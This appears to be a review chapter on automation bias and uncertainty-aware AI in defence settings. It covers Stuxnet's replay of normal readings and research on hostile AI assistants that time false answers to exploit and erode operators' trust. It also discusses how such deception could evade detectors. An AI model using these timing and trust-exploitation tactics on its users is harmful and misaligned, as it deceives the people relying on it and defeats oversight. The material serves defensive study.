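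The pilots took 47 seconds on average to react, with averages of 52 seconds for beginners, 47 for the middle group and 42 for the most experienced. But in every scenario, all the pilots seem to have first mistaken the problem for a failed radio or navigation instrument. The experienced pilots were more likely to radio for help when unsure.

Durieux and colleagues don't report how many pilots the spoofing deceived. They found that experienced pilots handled it better (*p* = 0.005), but the test appears to treat each pilot's three flights as independent, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

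The ten-second advantage for experienced pilots is plausible, but the published test doesn't support it. The test uses an F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the spread within them. Durieux and colleagues report an F of 221.90 and a critical value of 7.71, but the critical value for 30 pilots in three groups should be about 3.35. Their figures match a calculation that treats the level numbers 1, 2 and 3 as one group and the three average times as another, which shows only that the times, in seconds, are larger numbers than 1, 2 and 3.

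Experience made no significant difference to the workload pilots reported. The scores were fairly low overall, perhaps because a simulator carries no real danger. Experienced pilots trusted GPS slightly more, but this result (*p* = 0.055) was significant only at the 10 per cent threshold the researchers chose for an exploratory study, not at the usual 5 per cent. Pilots who spent longer looking at the main flight instruments tended to notice problems later, but the correlation was weak (0.19) and accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in reaction times.

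The measurements were also rough. The researchers tracked pilots' gaze by eye and with a stopwatch, and one observer coded all the behaviour that might indicate bias. By that coding, pilots at every experience level looked for evidence that confirmed their first guess, while overconfidence and fixation on the GPS were more common among the less experienced. Durieux and colleagues present these findings as ideas for later research.

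The simulator's moving map couldn't be spoofed, so it kept showing the aircraft's true position. A pilot who compared it with the main display could discover the diversion to the wrong airport. Real spoofing would probably falsify the map too, so the experiment may have made detection easier than it would be in a real flight.

### Normal readings during sabotage

The malware Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, was built to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs how it worked from the code and what is known about the plant. An early version attacked the system that protects the centrifuges from excess pressure. The malicious code sat between the sensors and the plant's control program. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The control-room screens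 would show normal operation, and any software alarms would receive the same recording and stay silent. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues), a separate analysis by the security company Symantec, also describes the recording and replay.

Frequent centrifuge breakdowns at Natanz also helped the attackers, because operators were used to seeing failed machines as grey dots on their screens. Langner argues that the attackers avoided sudden mass destruction and tried to wear the rotors out early, so the staff would have seen more failures of a familiar kind.

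A later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the rotors. It also suspended the control program, so the stored speed values stopped updating. Any screen that read them would have shown a frozen normal speed, which looks the same as a steady one. Staff could still have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again, if they had taken off their ear protection. Many accounts say that this version replayed recorded values, but Langner calls that the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

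Nobody outside the operation knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and Langner concedes that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause. The code is good evidence of what the attackers intended, but not of how the operators reacted.

A replay is difficult for an uncertainty-aware model to detect because a recording of normal operation is a very familiar input, so the model would probably report high confidence that operation was normal. A defender could look for sensor noise that repeats exactly, or compare the readings with those from a sensor whose signal takes a different route to the control room.

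Attackers still tamper with operators' screens. The FBI and six other US government bodies warn in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that hackers linked to Iran have manipulated the data on industrial control displays in several sectors. The hackers also interfered with the controllers' project files, and the attacks disrupted operations and caused financial losses.

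### From cockpit warnings to AI advice

Terrain and collision warnings follow fixed rules and come with a prescribed response. The pilots who climbed away from the false terrain were following procedure, so their response is weak evidence of automation bias. Operators are usually free to disagree with an AI adviser. Researchers have tested how people use such advice in a military task, although the wrong advice in their experiments was assigned at random rather than supplied by an attacker.

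Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer, then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, the probability of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, a peak of 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to the right one, so they only suggest that a little knowledge of AI makes people too willing to follow it.

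In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

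Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice questions right, against 52 per cent for the public, where guessing would give 50. The public were therefore close to guessing, which gave them a good reason to take advice. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the analysis can't separate the effect of training from other differences between cadets and civilians. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

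The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials against 4.6 per cent). This is sensible if the description is true, but it also means an attacker might influence well-trained operators by making a system look more reliable than it is.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust. That figure is probably too high. For the cadets, it is based on 516 trials. There were 236 cadets with five easy trials each, and if four-ninths of those trials came with AI advice, the total would be about 524. The count therefore seems to include nearly every easy trial with AI advice, even those in which a cadet had already chosen the right answer and kept it.

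The experiments may in some ways underestimate the danger from an attacker. About half the advice was wrong, whereas a fielded system would normally be right most of the time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An attacker who corrupts a few outputs of a good system would benefit from that tendency. The experiments also left out errors of omission, so they can't show what operators do when a hostile track never appears.

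The findings of the pilot studies apply best to settings where the operator has an independent view of the situation. Pilots could identify the false glide path from the runway lights and the false terrain warning from a clear view of the ground. An officer who receives an AI label for a distant radar track may have no comparable way to check it. False collision alerts also stood out because real ones are rare, but a false target among several hundred recommendations a day would not.

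Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* that human factors research has scarcely examined the effects of erroneous or manipulative information. Psychologists have studied such information mainly by asking people whether statements or headlines are true. They find that repetition makes a claim seem truer, and that a false claim can keep influencing people's judgement after it has been corrected. If the same is true of radar tracks, a crew might remain wary of an aircraft after the system has withdrawn its "hostile" label.

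## Exploiting the operator's trust over time

An operator who works with the same system every day judges each new output partly by how earlier ones turned out. If he notices errors, he relies on the system less, and later attacks become less effective. If the system has been right for weeks, he has less reason to check it, because checking takes effort and rarely finds anything. An attacker who can choose when to act may therefore do more harm with one false output than with several in a row.

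Software developers' use of AI agents suggests how checking can lapse. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for permission before certain actions, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. The company takes this as a sign that review can become habitual. The figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless and careful reviewers would approve them too. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more autonomy. The agent may deserve that trust, but users will then check a false output less closely than they would have at the start.

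### How reliance changes from task to task

Fan and colleagues represent reliance as a single number that moves with the system's record. After each task, the operator in effect gives the system a score between 0 and 1. His reliance before the next task is a weighted average of his previous reliance and that score:

new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest score

The weight α sets how much the past counts. If reliance is at or above a threshold, the operator accepts the output without forming his own judgement; otherwise, he decides alone.

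Suppose an operator's reliance is 0.8, the threshold is 0.7, and the system makes a bad error that scores 0.3. If the operator has a short memory (α = 0.2), his reliance drops to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40 and he stops relying on the system. If he has a long memory (α = 0.8), his reliance drops only to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, which still meets the threshold, so he accepts the next output too.

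The full model adds four other influences on reliance. Self-confidence and task risk lower it, while time pressure and complexity raise it. Fan and colleagues cite studies with conflicting findings on risk and complexity, and set all four influences to zero when they analyse the timing of attacks.

The formula treats good and bad experiences alike, although Fan and colleagues cite evidence that bad ones weigh more. It also ignores the length of the record: an error lowers reliance from 0.8 by the same amount after ten good tasks as after a thousand. A model by Guo and Yang, which Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, extend to teams, counts successes and failures instead. If both carry equal weight, expected trust is

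(1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

One failure after ten successes lowers a system's reputation score from 0.92 to 0.85, but one failure after a hundred successes lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.98. A long record would therefore protect the system's reputation against an isolated error, whether accidental or planted. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) instead infers a person's changing trust from their behaviour and examines how that trust depends on the stakes and on experience with the system.

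### One attack in ten tasks

Fan and colleagues use their formula to compare attacking the first of a series of tasks with attacking the last. In an example with ten tasks, a successful attack causes a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.2 when the operator accepts the unattacked model's answer and 0.1 when he decides alone. He trusts the model at first, but after a single attack he decides alone on every remaining task.

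An attack on the first task succeeds, and the operator handles the other nine himself:

(1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.19

If the attack comes on the last task, he accepts the model's ordinary answers nine times before it succeeds:

(9 × 0.2 + 1) / 10 = 0.28

The average loss is almost 50% higher under the late attack than under the early one, but the attack itself adds 0.1 to the average in both cases. The difference of 0.09 comes from the other nine tasks, where the model makes more ordinary errors than the operator would. With no attack, the average loss would be 0.20, so the early attack leaves the operator slightly better off, because it makes him stop relying on a model that performs worse than he does.

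The order reverses if the human is worse than the model, and the early attack then does more damage. With a human loss of 0.3, the early attack gives an average loss of 0.37, while the late one still gives 0.28. Fan and colleagues state this condition, and it matters in air defence, where a computer may well follow two hundred tracks better than a tired officer.

The same losses, with a human loss of 0.1 again, give these results for two attacks:

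| Attacked tasks | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| First | 0.19 |
| Last | 0.28 |
| First and second | 0.19 |
| Ninth and tenth | 0.27 |
| First and tenth | 0.29 to 0.35 |

A second attack immediately after the first achieves nothing, since the operator is already ignoring the model. Two attacks at the end do slightly less harm than one. When one attack comes at the start and the other at the end, the loss depends on how soon the operator starts relying on the model again between them.

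Fan and colleagues let the operator's trust recover in the two-attack case but not in the one-attack case. However, an operator who can return to the model after an attack on the first task can do so whether or not a second attack follows. If the operator decided alone for only one task before returning, a single early attack would give an average loss of 0.27, almost the same as a late one, so waiting would have almost no advantage. The case against attacking twice in quick succession is stronger, because it assumes only that the operator reacts to the first attack.

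### Assumptions behind the timing result

The derivation assumes that reliance changes fast, with a low α, so that one attack breaks the operator's trust. But in their simulation, Fan and colleagues set α to 0.8, which makes reliance change slowly. They start reliance at 0.8 and set the threshold at 0.7. In the comparison of two-attack strategies, an attacked task scores 0.3 and any other task scores 0.7. If these scores alone drive the change, one attack on the first task leaves reliance at exactly 0.70, and the operator keeps accepting outputs.

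The recovery is also hard to reproduce from the published values. Fan and colleagues report that reliance partly recovered between two well-separated attacks and that the later attack then worked better. With the published values, however, once reliance has fallen below the 0.7 threshold, tasks that score 0.7 bring it closer to the threshold but never back to it. Their main result, that two attacks in ten tasks did the most harm and further attacks added little or nothing, also needs caution because it comes from simulated operators and the best number of attacks varied somewhat with the settings.

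Fan and colleagues also assume that an attack can't fool the human. This is reasonable for a doctored image that a person reads correctly at a glance, but not for a decoy drone that gives the radar the same echo as an armed one. An operator who distrusts the classifier and studies the echo himself will make the same mistake as the classifier, so his distrust doesn't protect him and the attacker has no reason to hold back.

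The attacker in the analysis knows everything, including the operator's threshold and his current reliance. A real attacker might at best see what the crew does, and the crew changes between shifts. The analysis also assumes that the operator learns of every successful attack before the next task. If he did not, the score would stay high and nothing would lower his reliance, so an attacker could corrupt all ten tasks and cause an average loss of 1.

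### A hostile assistant in a quiz team

Musaffar and colleagues tested how a hostile AI assistant affected 75 university students in 25 teams of three. Each team played 25 rounds of a quiz with the assistant. In each round, the members answered a question individually, saw the assistant's answer, and discussed it. They then divided points among themselves and the assistant based on how much they trusted each answer. The team's score was the number of points it had given to those who were right. The team saw the correct answer at the end of each round.

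The assistant was honest and 75 per cent accurate for the first ten rounds, then hostile for the last 15, when it mixed true answers with false ones. Thirteen teams faced an attacker that used a data-driven model of trust, and their scores fell significantly compared with the honest rounds (*p* < 0.01). The other 12 faced an attacker that used a cognitive model, drawn from psychology. Their scores also fell, but not significantly (*p* = 0.12). With only 12 teams, this doesn't show that the attack was harmless.

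The data-driven attacker also did significantly more harm than the other one (*p* < 0.05), which suggests that the timing of the lies mattered. This is not proof, because the two attackers may have lied at different rates. Bad advice would also have done some harm whatever its timing, but no team played with an assistant that became less accurate at random, so the amount is unknown.

The teams learned to distrust the assistant, giving its answers fewer points as its failures mounted. This trend was clear under the data-driven attacker (*p* < 0.001). Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the distrust came too late to prevent significant harm. The teams also did not shift their trust towards their best player or away from their worst, so they made poor use of the human knowledge they had. The conference version, *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), adds that the cognitive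 model predicted how people rate their teammates almost as well as the data-driven one did, though an attacker that predicts trust well may still exploit it badly.

The researchers also replayed the games and had several language models divide the points in place of the human teams. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the teams over the whole game, but the attacks significantly lowered every model's score.

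A language model may be more useful for detecting a hostile assistant. In *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) gave models the records of the same 25 teams and tested whether they could identify hostile assistants. With ten rounds of play, the best model was right 82 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. With a single round, models without special training classified every assistant as honest. After training on 50 rounds, one model detected every hostile round but also raised a false alarm in 17.8 per cent of honest ones. Classifying an assistant as hostile only after three alarms gave about 78 per cent accuracy over the game. A simple count would not work in a system that runs for months, because at that rate an honest assistant would set off three alarms in about 17 rounds.

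The method description is also inconsistent about whether the detectors saw the correct answers. If they did, the results may not carry over to work where nobody knows the answer yet. The attacker did not account for a detector, and the researchers warn that an attacker who did might learn to look cooperative.

### When the truth comes late or never

The quiz teams could correct their trust because they saw the right answer within minutes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people don't see the right answer. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. On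 the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

In one experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation with a model. On the fifth question, they adopted the model's answer 95 per cent of the time if it had always been right before, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. When a model with a perfect record argued for a false answer, students adopted that answer 96 per cent of the time. Although this last figure comes from 24 people answering a question they had felt unsure about, it is direct evidence that a good record can lead people to accept a false answer.

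Without feedback, the model's record made no such difference. Jones and colleagues report that people followed a consistently wrong model 48 per cent of the time and a consistently right one 38 per cent. With feedback, the rates were 21 and 67 per cent. These are lower than the rates for the 123 students, probably because later experiments ended with a question that people felt sure about. Reliance also tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors, so an attacker may not need a long honest period to earn trust.

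Even the students who got feedback could not tell why a model gave bad advice. Those with the consistently wrong model rated honest error (5.7 on a seven-point scale) and deliberate deception (5.9) as about equally likely. An operator in a contested environment needs to know which it is, because a faulty model needs repair, while an attack may require changing the sensors or data sources.

Military feedback is often slow, partial or absent. A crew that destroys a distant track may never learn what it was. A decision not to fire leaves no wreckage, and a photograph of a destroyed building can show that the strike hit the right coordinates but not who was inside. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that a hostile assistant may do more harm where feedback isn't immediate. They also point out that their data-driven model needs accurate information about performance, so slow feedback would also hinder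 an attacker that relies on this model.

An attacker can also make errors harder to notice. *When AI Persuades* (2026) examines false outputs that come with plausible explanations, which keep the user's trust high. Even when users get feedback about errors, it may not correct their trust. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates three kinds of failure: people's stated belief about the system doesn't change, it changes too little, or it changes but they rely on the system as much as before. A commander who thinks less of a targeting tool after reading a critical report, but approves its next recommendation at the usual speed, would be an example of the third.

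When operators wouldn't otherwise learn whether an output was correct, a defender can check a sample. If staff check a random tenth of accepted outputs against an independent source, however good the system's record, and each check reliably exposes a false output, an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of getting one false output through undetected, a 35 per cent chance of getting ten through, and about a 0.5 per cent chance of getting fifty through. Such checks would rarely stop the first attack, but they would limit a long campaign. Randomised cross-checks also help because the attacker can't predict when the operator will accept an output without verification, which is why Fan and colleagues recommend them.

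### Making people abandon a sound system

Some attackers want people to notice the errors. *Erode AI Model Integrity*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US research organisation MITRE, describes adversaries who degrade a model to wear down confidence in it over time. The victim then wastes time and money repairing the model and doing its work by hand. MITRE's *Erode Dataset Integrity* describes a similar attack, in which corrupted data makes users trust a dataset less and spend effort correcting it.

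The harm can outlast the attack. Suppose a system errs in 4 per cent of cases and an operator working alone errs in 20 per cent. If a few planted errors make the operator ignore the system for the next hundred cases, he will make about 16 more errors than if he had followed it, without any further action by the attacker. Pilots who switched off a working collision alert after false alarms took a similar risk.

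In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested which errors damage trust most. They asked 225 people to identify birds in photographs with the help of a model that was 96 per cent accurate. In the first 16 tasks, the researchers altered five images so that the model gave a wrong answer. They chose these images at random for some participants, and for others they chose images that most people find easy. Everyone then did the same ten further tasks, in which the model was always right.

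People who had seen the model fail on easy images agreed with it less often in those ten tasks (*p* = 0.031). The effect was small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation between people. Their self-reported trust was also lower, but not significantly (*p* = 0.07), and the groups did not differ significantly in how often people gave up their own answer for the model's. It made no clear difference whether the model's wrong answer was a random species or the one it rated least similar to the bird. The experiment had no group without attacks, so it can't show how far the attacks lowered reliance overall. Lu and colleagues then designed a method for timing such attacks, but tested it only on simulated people.

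The finding makes sense, because a person who is sure a bird is a gull knows at once that a model calling it something else is wrong. It also means that an attacker who wants to destroy trust would choose easy cases, while one who wants to cause a wrong action would avoid them. A defender who tests a system only on hard, ambiguous inputs would miss attacks on trust. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest making models especially robust on easy cases, or planting bait among them to detect an attacker.

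Making operators more suspicious of the model is a poor general remedy. In Fan and colleagues' simulation, operators who required a better track record from the model before relying on it were less vulnerable to attack. But in the main set-up, the simulated operator was more accurate than the model, so he lost nothing by ignoring it. When the model is more accurate than the operator, a stricter threshold makes it easier for an attacker to make the operator abandon the model.

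*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests an assistant that gives reasons for its advice when the user's trust is low and reasons against it when trust is high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent in tests with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. But the assistant has to estimate the operator's trust from moment to moment, and an attacker who gained access to that estimate would know when the operator was least likely to check its advice.

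## How uncertainty-aware models can limit deception

A system's good record does little to help an operator decide whether to check its next output, and an attacker may be counting on the operator to trust that record. An uncertainty-aware model is meant to warn the operator when a particular output is uncertain.

Military researchers had deception in mind when they took up uncertainty-aware models. Kaplan (2018), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI&ML for Effective Decision Making*, a US Army Research Laboratory presentation, listed "deception from persistent threats" among the conditions in which AI would have to learn. Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML*, give the example of a peacekeeping force that needs a safe route through a city it has only recently taken over. A camera in a market can detect violence, but the system has little local data to train on, so an answer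 of "safe" may be close to a guess. If the system also reports how little evidence it has, the commander can decide at once, think further or look for more information.

The argument applies to deception if deceptive inputs tend to be unusual. A new decoy or a painted pattern probably resembles nothing in the training data, so it should raise the model's epistemic uncertainty. The system can then wait for another radar return, point a different sensor at the object or defer to the operator. But some deceptions look ordinary, such as a decoy with the radar echo of an armed drone or a replayed recording of normal operation.

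*Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from DAIS, a military research alliance that included Cardiff University and the Army laboratory, argues that a target classifier could alert decision makers when conditions have changed so much that its advice is no longer reliable. Accuracy rises when the classifier defers the most uncertain cases, but DAIS had tested its methods only on simulated and academic data. Guedj (2025) proposes a similar arrangement against disinformation, which would also estimate whom the content could influence and how, and send analysts the items with the highest risk.

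### Many models in place of one

An ordinary neural network has one fixed set of weights, the numbers it learned in training. It produces a probability for each label, but that probability doesn't show whether other weights that fit the training data equally well would have given a different answer.

A Bayesian neural network uses a whole distribution of weights. Its designer starts with a prior *p*(*w*), which describes plausible weights *w* before training. The training data *D* turn this into a posterior, which favours weights that explain the data:

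*p*(*w* | *D*) ∝ *p*(*D* | *w*) × *p*(*w*)

For a new input *x*, the network averages the predictions of all possible weights, each counted according to its posterior probability:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) d*w*

Plausible sets of weights give mostly similar predictions for inputs near the training data. Their predictions spread out for inputs far from the training data, which doesn't constrain them there, and this spread measures epistemic uncertainty.

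Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws sample weights from the posterior, comes closest, but *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) reports that it is practical only for networks with a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference assumes a simple shape for the posterior, usually a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjusts the curves to fit. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of an already trained network, based on how quickly the errors grow as the weights change. Engineers often apply it only to the last layer, which avoids retraining but ignores any uncertainty in the earlier layers.

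Monte Carlo dropout is even simpler. Many networks are trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of their units so that they don't depend too much on any one. If dropout stays on after training, the network gives slightly different answers each time it processes the same radar image. The average of these answers serves as the prediction, and their spread serves as an estimate of its uncertainty.

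These approximations mostly explore small variations on one solution. To build a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks, often five, from different random starting points and average their predictions. The networks tend to settle on quite different solutions, so they are more likely to disagree about an unfamiliar input. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe deep ensembles as the standard against which researchers judge other methods, though the advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. Imitations that need less computation can lose the benefit. In BatchEnsemble, for example, the members share most of their weights and turn out to be nearly identical.

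### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

An ensemble's average can hide the reason for its uncertainty. Entropy makes the reason easier to find. For a set of probabilities, it is

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

which is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. For an ensemble of *M* networks with average prediction p̄, the standard split is

*H*(p̄) = (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*p*ₘ) + epistemic part

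The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks' predictions is the aleatoric part. The remainder is the epistemic part, also called the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which measures how much the networks disagree.

Take four networks that must decide whether a radar return comes from an armed drone or a bird:

| Return | Probability of "armed drone" from each network | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
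|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Unfamiliar, with cautious networks | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A display showing only the average would give 50 per cent for each of the last three returns. The split distinguishes the ambiguous return, for which every network gives about 50 per cent, from the unfamiliar one, for which the networks' predictions conflict.

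The last row shows a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg discuss. The networks favour opposite answers, but because each has low confidence, the formula assigns nearly all the uncertainty to the data. Other measures compare the networks in pairs to detect this disagreement, but they require more computation. Gillis and Trappenberg also call the split between data and model uncertainty a modelling convention, since uncertainty that is irreducible for a radar classifier may be reducible for a system with a second sensor.

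For a numerical output such as speed, variances replace entropies. Suppose three networks estimate an object's speed at 45, 50 and 55 metres per second, each with a variance of 4. The aleatoric uncertainty is the average variance, 4, and the epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the three estimates, about 17. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from disagreement between the networks.

### Estimates from a single run

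Running several networks takes time, which has led researchers to look for methods that give an estimate in one run. An evidential model produces an amount of evidence *e*ₖ, zero or more, for each of *K* labels. With *S* as the sum of all the values *e*ₖ + 1, Kaplan and colleagues' formulas give

probability of label *k* = (*e*ₖ + 1) / *S*

uncertainty = *K* / *S*

With two labels, evidence of 18 for "drone" and none for "bird" gives "drone" a probability of 95 per cent, with an uncertainty of 0.1. Evidence of 9 for each gives 50 per cent and the same low uncertainty, because the model has seen many similar cases, some labelled "drone" and others "bird". With no evidence for either, the probability is still 50 per cent, but the uncertainty is 1.

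The "evidence" is a learned output, though, not a count of real examples. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that evidential models with different epistemic uncertainties can have the same training loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. The data alone therefore don't determine which uncertainty is right. Basic evidential models also tend to be overconfident about inputs very unlike their training data. One remedy, called a prior network, is to train the model on deliberately strange examples, but its success depends on how well those examples represent the inputs the model will receive, so a defender would have to anticipate the kind of deception.

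Distance-based methods measure how far a new input lies from the training examples. They use the network's internal features, the numbers it computes before choosing a label, because distances between raw images mean little. One such method compares the input with the centre of each class:

similarity = exp(−*d*² / 2*s*²)

Here *d* is the distance and *s* sets the scale. With *s* = 1, an input 0.5 units from the "drone" centre has a similarity of 0.88, while one 3 units away has 0.01. An input with low similarity to every class is unfamiliar. A related method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), measures how densely the training examples cluster around the new input's features. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

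All three need features that preserve the distances between inputs, because a network may otherwise place a strange object beside a familiar one. SNGP limits how much each layer can stretch its input for this reason. An adversarial example can also break this assumption. If a pattern on a tank moves the tank's features into the middle of the "truck" cluster, there is no unusual distance to detect.

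Language models need another approach, because two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. To compute semantic entropy, a program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers mean "armed" and three mean "decoy", the result is 0.88 bits. Semantic entropy can reveal an answer the model has made up, but if the documents behind all ten answers contain a planted report, the answers may all repeat the same falsehood.

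### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction works with any of these models. It replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. A common version works like this:

1. Set aside labelled cases that the model has not trained on, say 99 radar tracks.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its true label, so that bad predictions score high.
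3. Choose a permitted error rate δ, say 10 per cent, and sort the scores. With *n* cases, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, which is the 90th here.
4. For a new track, include every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the 90th score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15 per cent. A track with probabilities of 70 per cent for a drone, 25 for a decoy and 5 for a bird gets the set {drone, decoy}. The guarantee is

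P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee holds even if the underlying model is poor, though a poor model produces large, unhelpful sets. But it requires the new case and the set-aside cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new track could equally have been one of the 99. An opponent who introduces a new decoy breaks this condition, and the guarantee no longer applies.

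The guarantee is also an average over all traffic. Suppose 95 per cent of tracks are airliners, whose sets contain the right label 94 per cent of the time, and the rest are hostile drones, whose sets contain it only 14 per cent of the time. The overall rate is still 90 per cent.

An adaptive version from 2021 deals with data that change over time. After each case, it updates the working error rate δₜ:

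δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − missₜ)

A miss counts as 1 and a success as 0, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. Each miss lowers the working rate, which makes the next sets larger. But the method needs the true label after each case, which an air-defence crew often can't supply. It also controls only the long-run share of misses, so they may still cluster during an attack.

### When the right answer is missing

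However good the method, a model can divide its probability only among the possibilities that its designers have included. An illustrative example shows how much this matters. Suppose a certain radar return has a probability of 0.8 if the object is an armed drone, 0.75 if it is a decoy and 0.01 if it is a bird. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into the probability of each possibility *h* given the return *r*:

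P(*h* | *r*) = P(*r* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*r* | *h*′) P(*h*′)

If the model includes only drones and birds and treats them as equally likely beforehand, the result for a drone is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.01), or 99 per cent. Now add the decoy, with prior probabilities of 0.4 for a drone, 0.4 for a decoy and 0.2 for a bird:

| Possibility | Prior | Radar likelihood | After radar | Second sensor's likelihood | After both |
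|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone | 0.4 | 0.8 | 51% | 0.6 | 86% |
| Decoy | 0.4 | 0.75 | 48% | 0.1 | 14% |
| Bird | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.01 | under 0.1% |

The same return now gives only a 51 per cent probability that the object is an armed drone. If an independent sensor then gives a reading that is six times as likely from an armed drone as from a decoy, the probability rises to 86 per cent.

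Neither more data on drones and birds nor an ensemble would have corrected the 99 per cent, since five networks trained on the same two labels could all agree. The second sensor's likelihoods can also go out of date. If a new decoy imitates an armed drone's heat well enough to raise the decoy's likelihood from 0.1 to 0.55, the correct result after both readings is 54 per cent, but a model that still uses the old figure will give 86 per cent.

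Bayes' rule also doesn't show when a return fits none of the possibilities. Suppose the radar likelihoods are 0.002 for a drone, 0.00002 for a decoy and 0.00001 for a bird. The probability of a drone is again 99 per cent, because the rule only compares the explanations with one another. The overall probability of the return is 0.0008, compared with 0.62 for the return in the table. Checking this overall probability would reveal the misfit, and distance and density methods attempt something similar. The system could then report "none of these", which for a new type of decoy is closer to the truth than any label it has.

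### From probability to action

A probability leads to a decision only when combined with the cost of being wrong. Bayesian decision theory recommends the action *a* with the lowest expected loss:

best action = the *a* that minimises Σ P(*h* | data) × loss(*a*, *h*)

Suppose that missing an armed drone carries a loss of 10 units and using one of the last interceptors carries a loss of 6, whatever it hits. Firing then has the lower expected loss when the probability of an armed drone exceeds 60 per cent. The model that omits decoys recommends firing. The model that includes them recommends holding fire, because the expected loss from holding is 5.1, compared with 6 from firing. It switches to firing if the second sensor's reading points to a drone.

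The same calculation gives the value of checking a second sensor. If the likelihoods in the table are the chances that this sensor reports "armed", and the crew fires only after that report, the expected loss falls from 5.1 to 4.2. Waiting for the sensor is therefore worthwhile if the delay adds less than about 0.9 units to the expected loss. Proponents' advice to look again is sound here, but only if there is enough time and the second sensor remains independent.

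These recommendations depend on the priors, and the share of decoys changes from night to night. Robust Bayesian methods consider a set *Q* of plausible probability distributions and choose the action whose worst expected loss is smallest:

robust action = the *a* that minimises the maximum, over *q* in *Q*, of the expected loss under *q*

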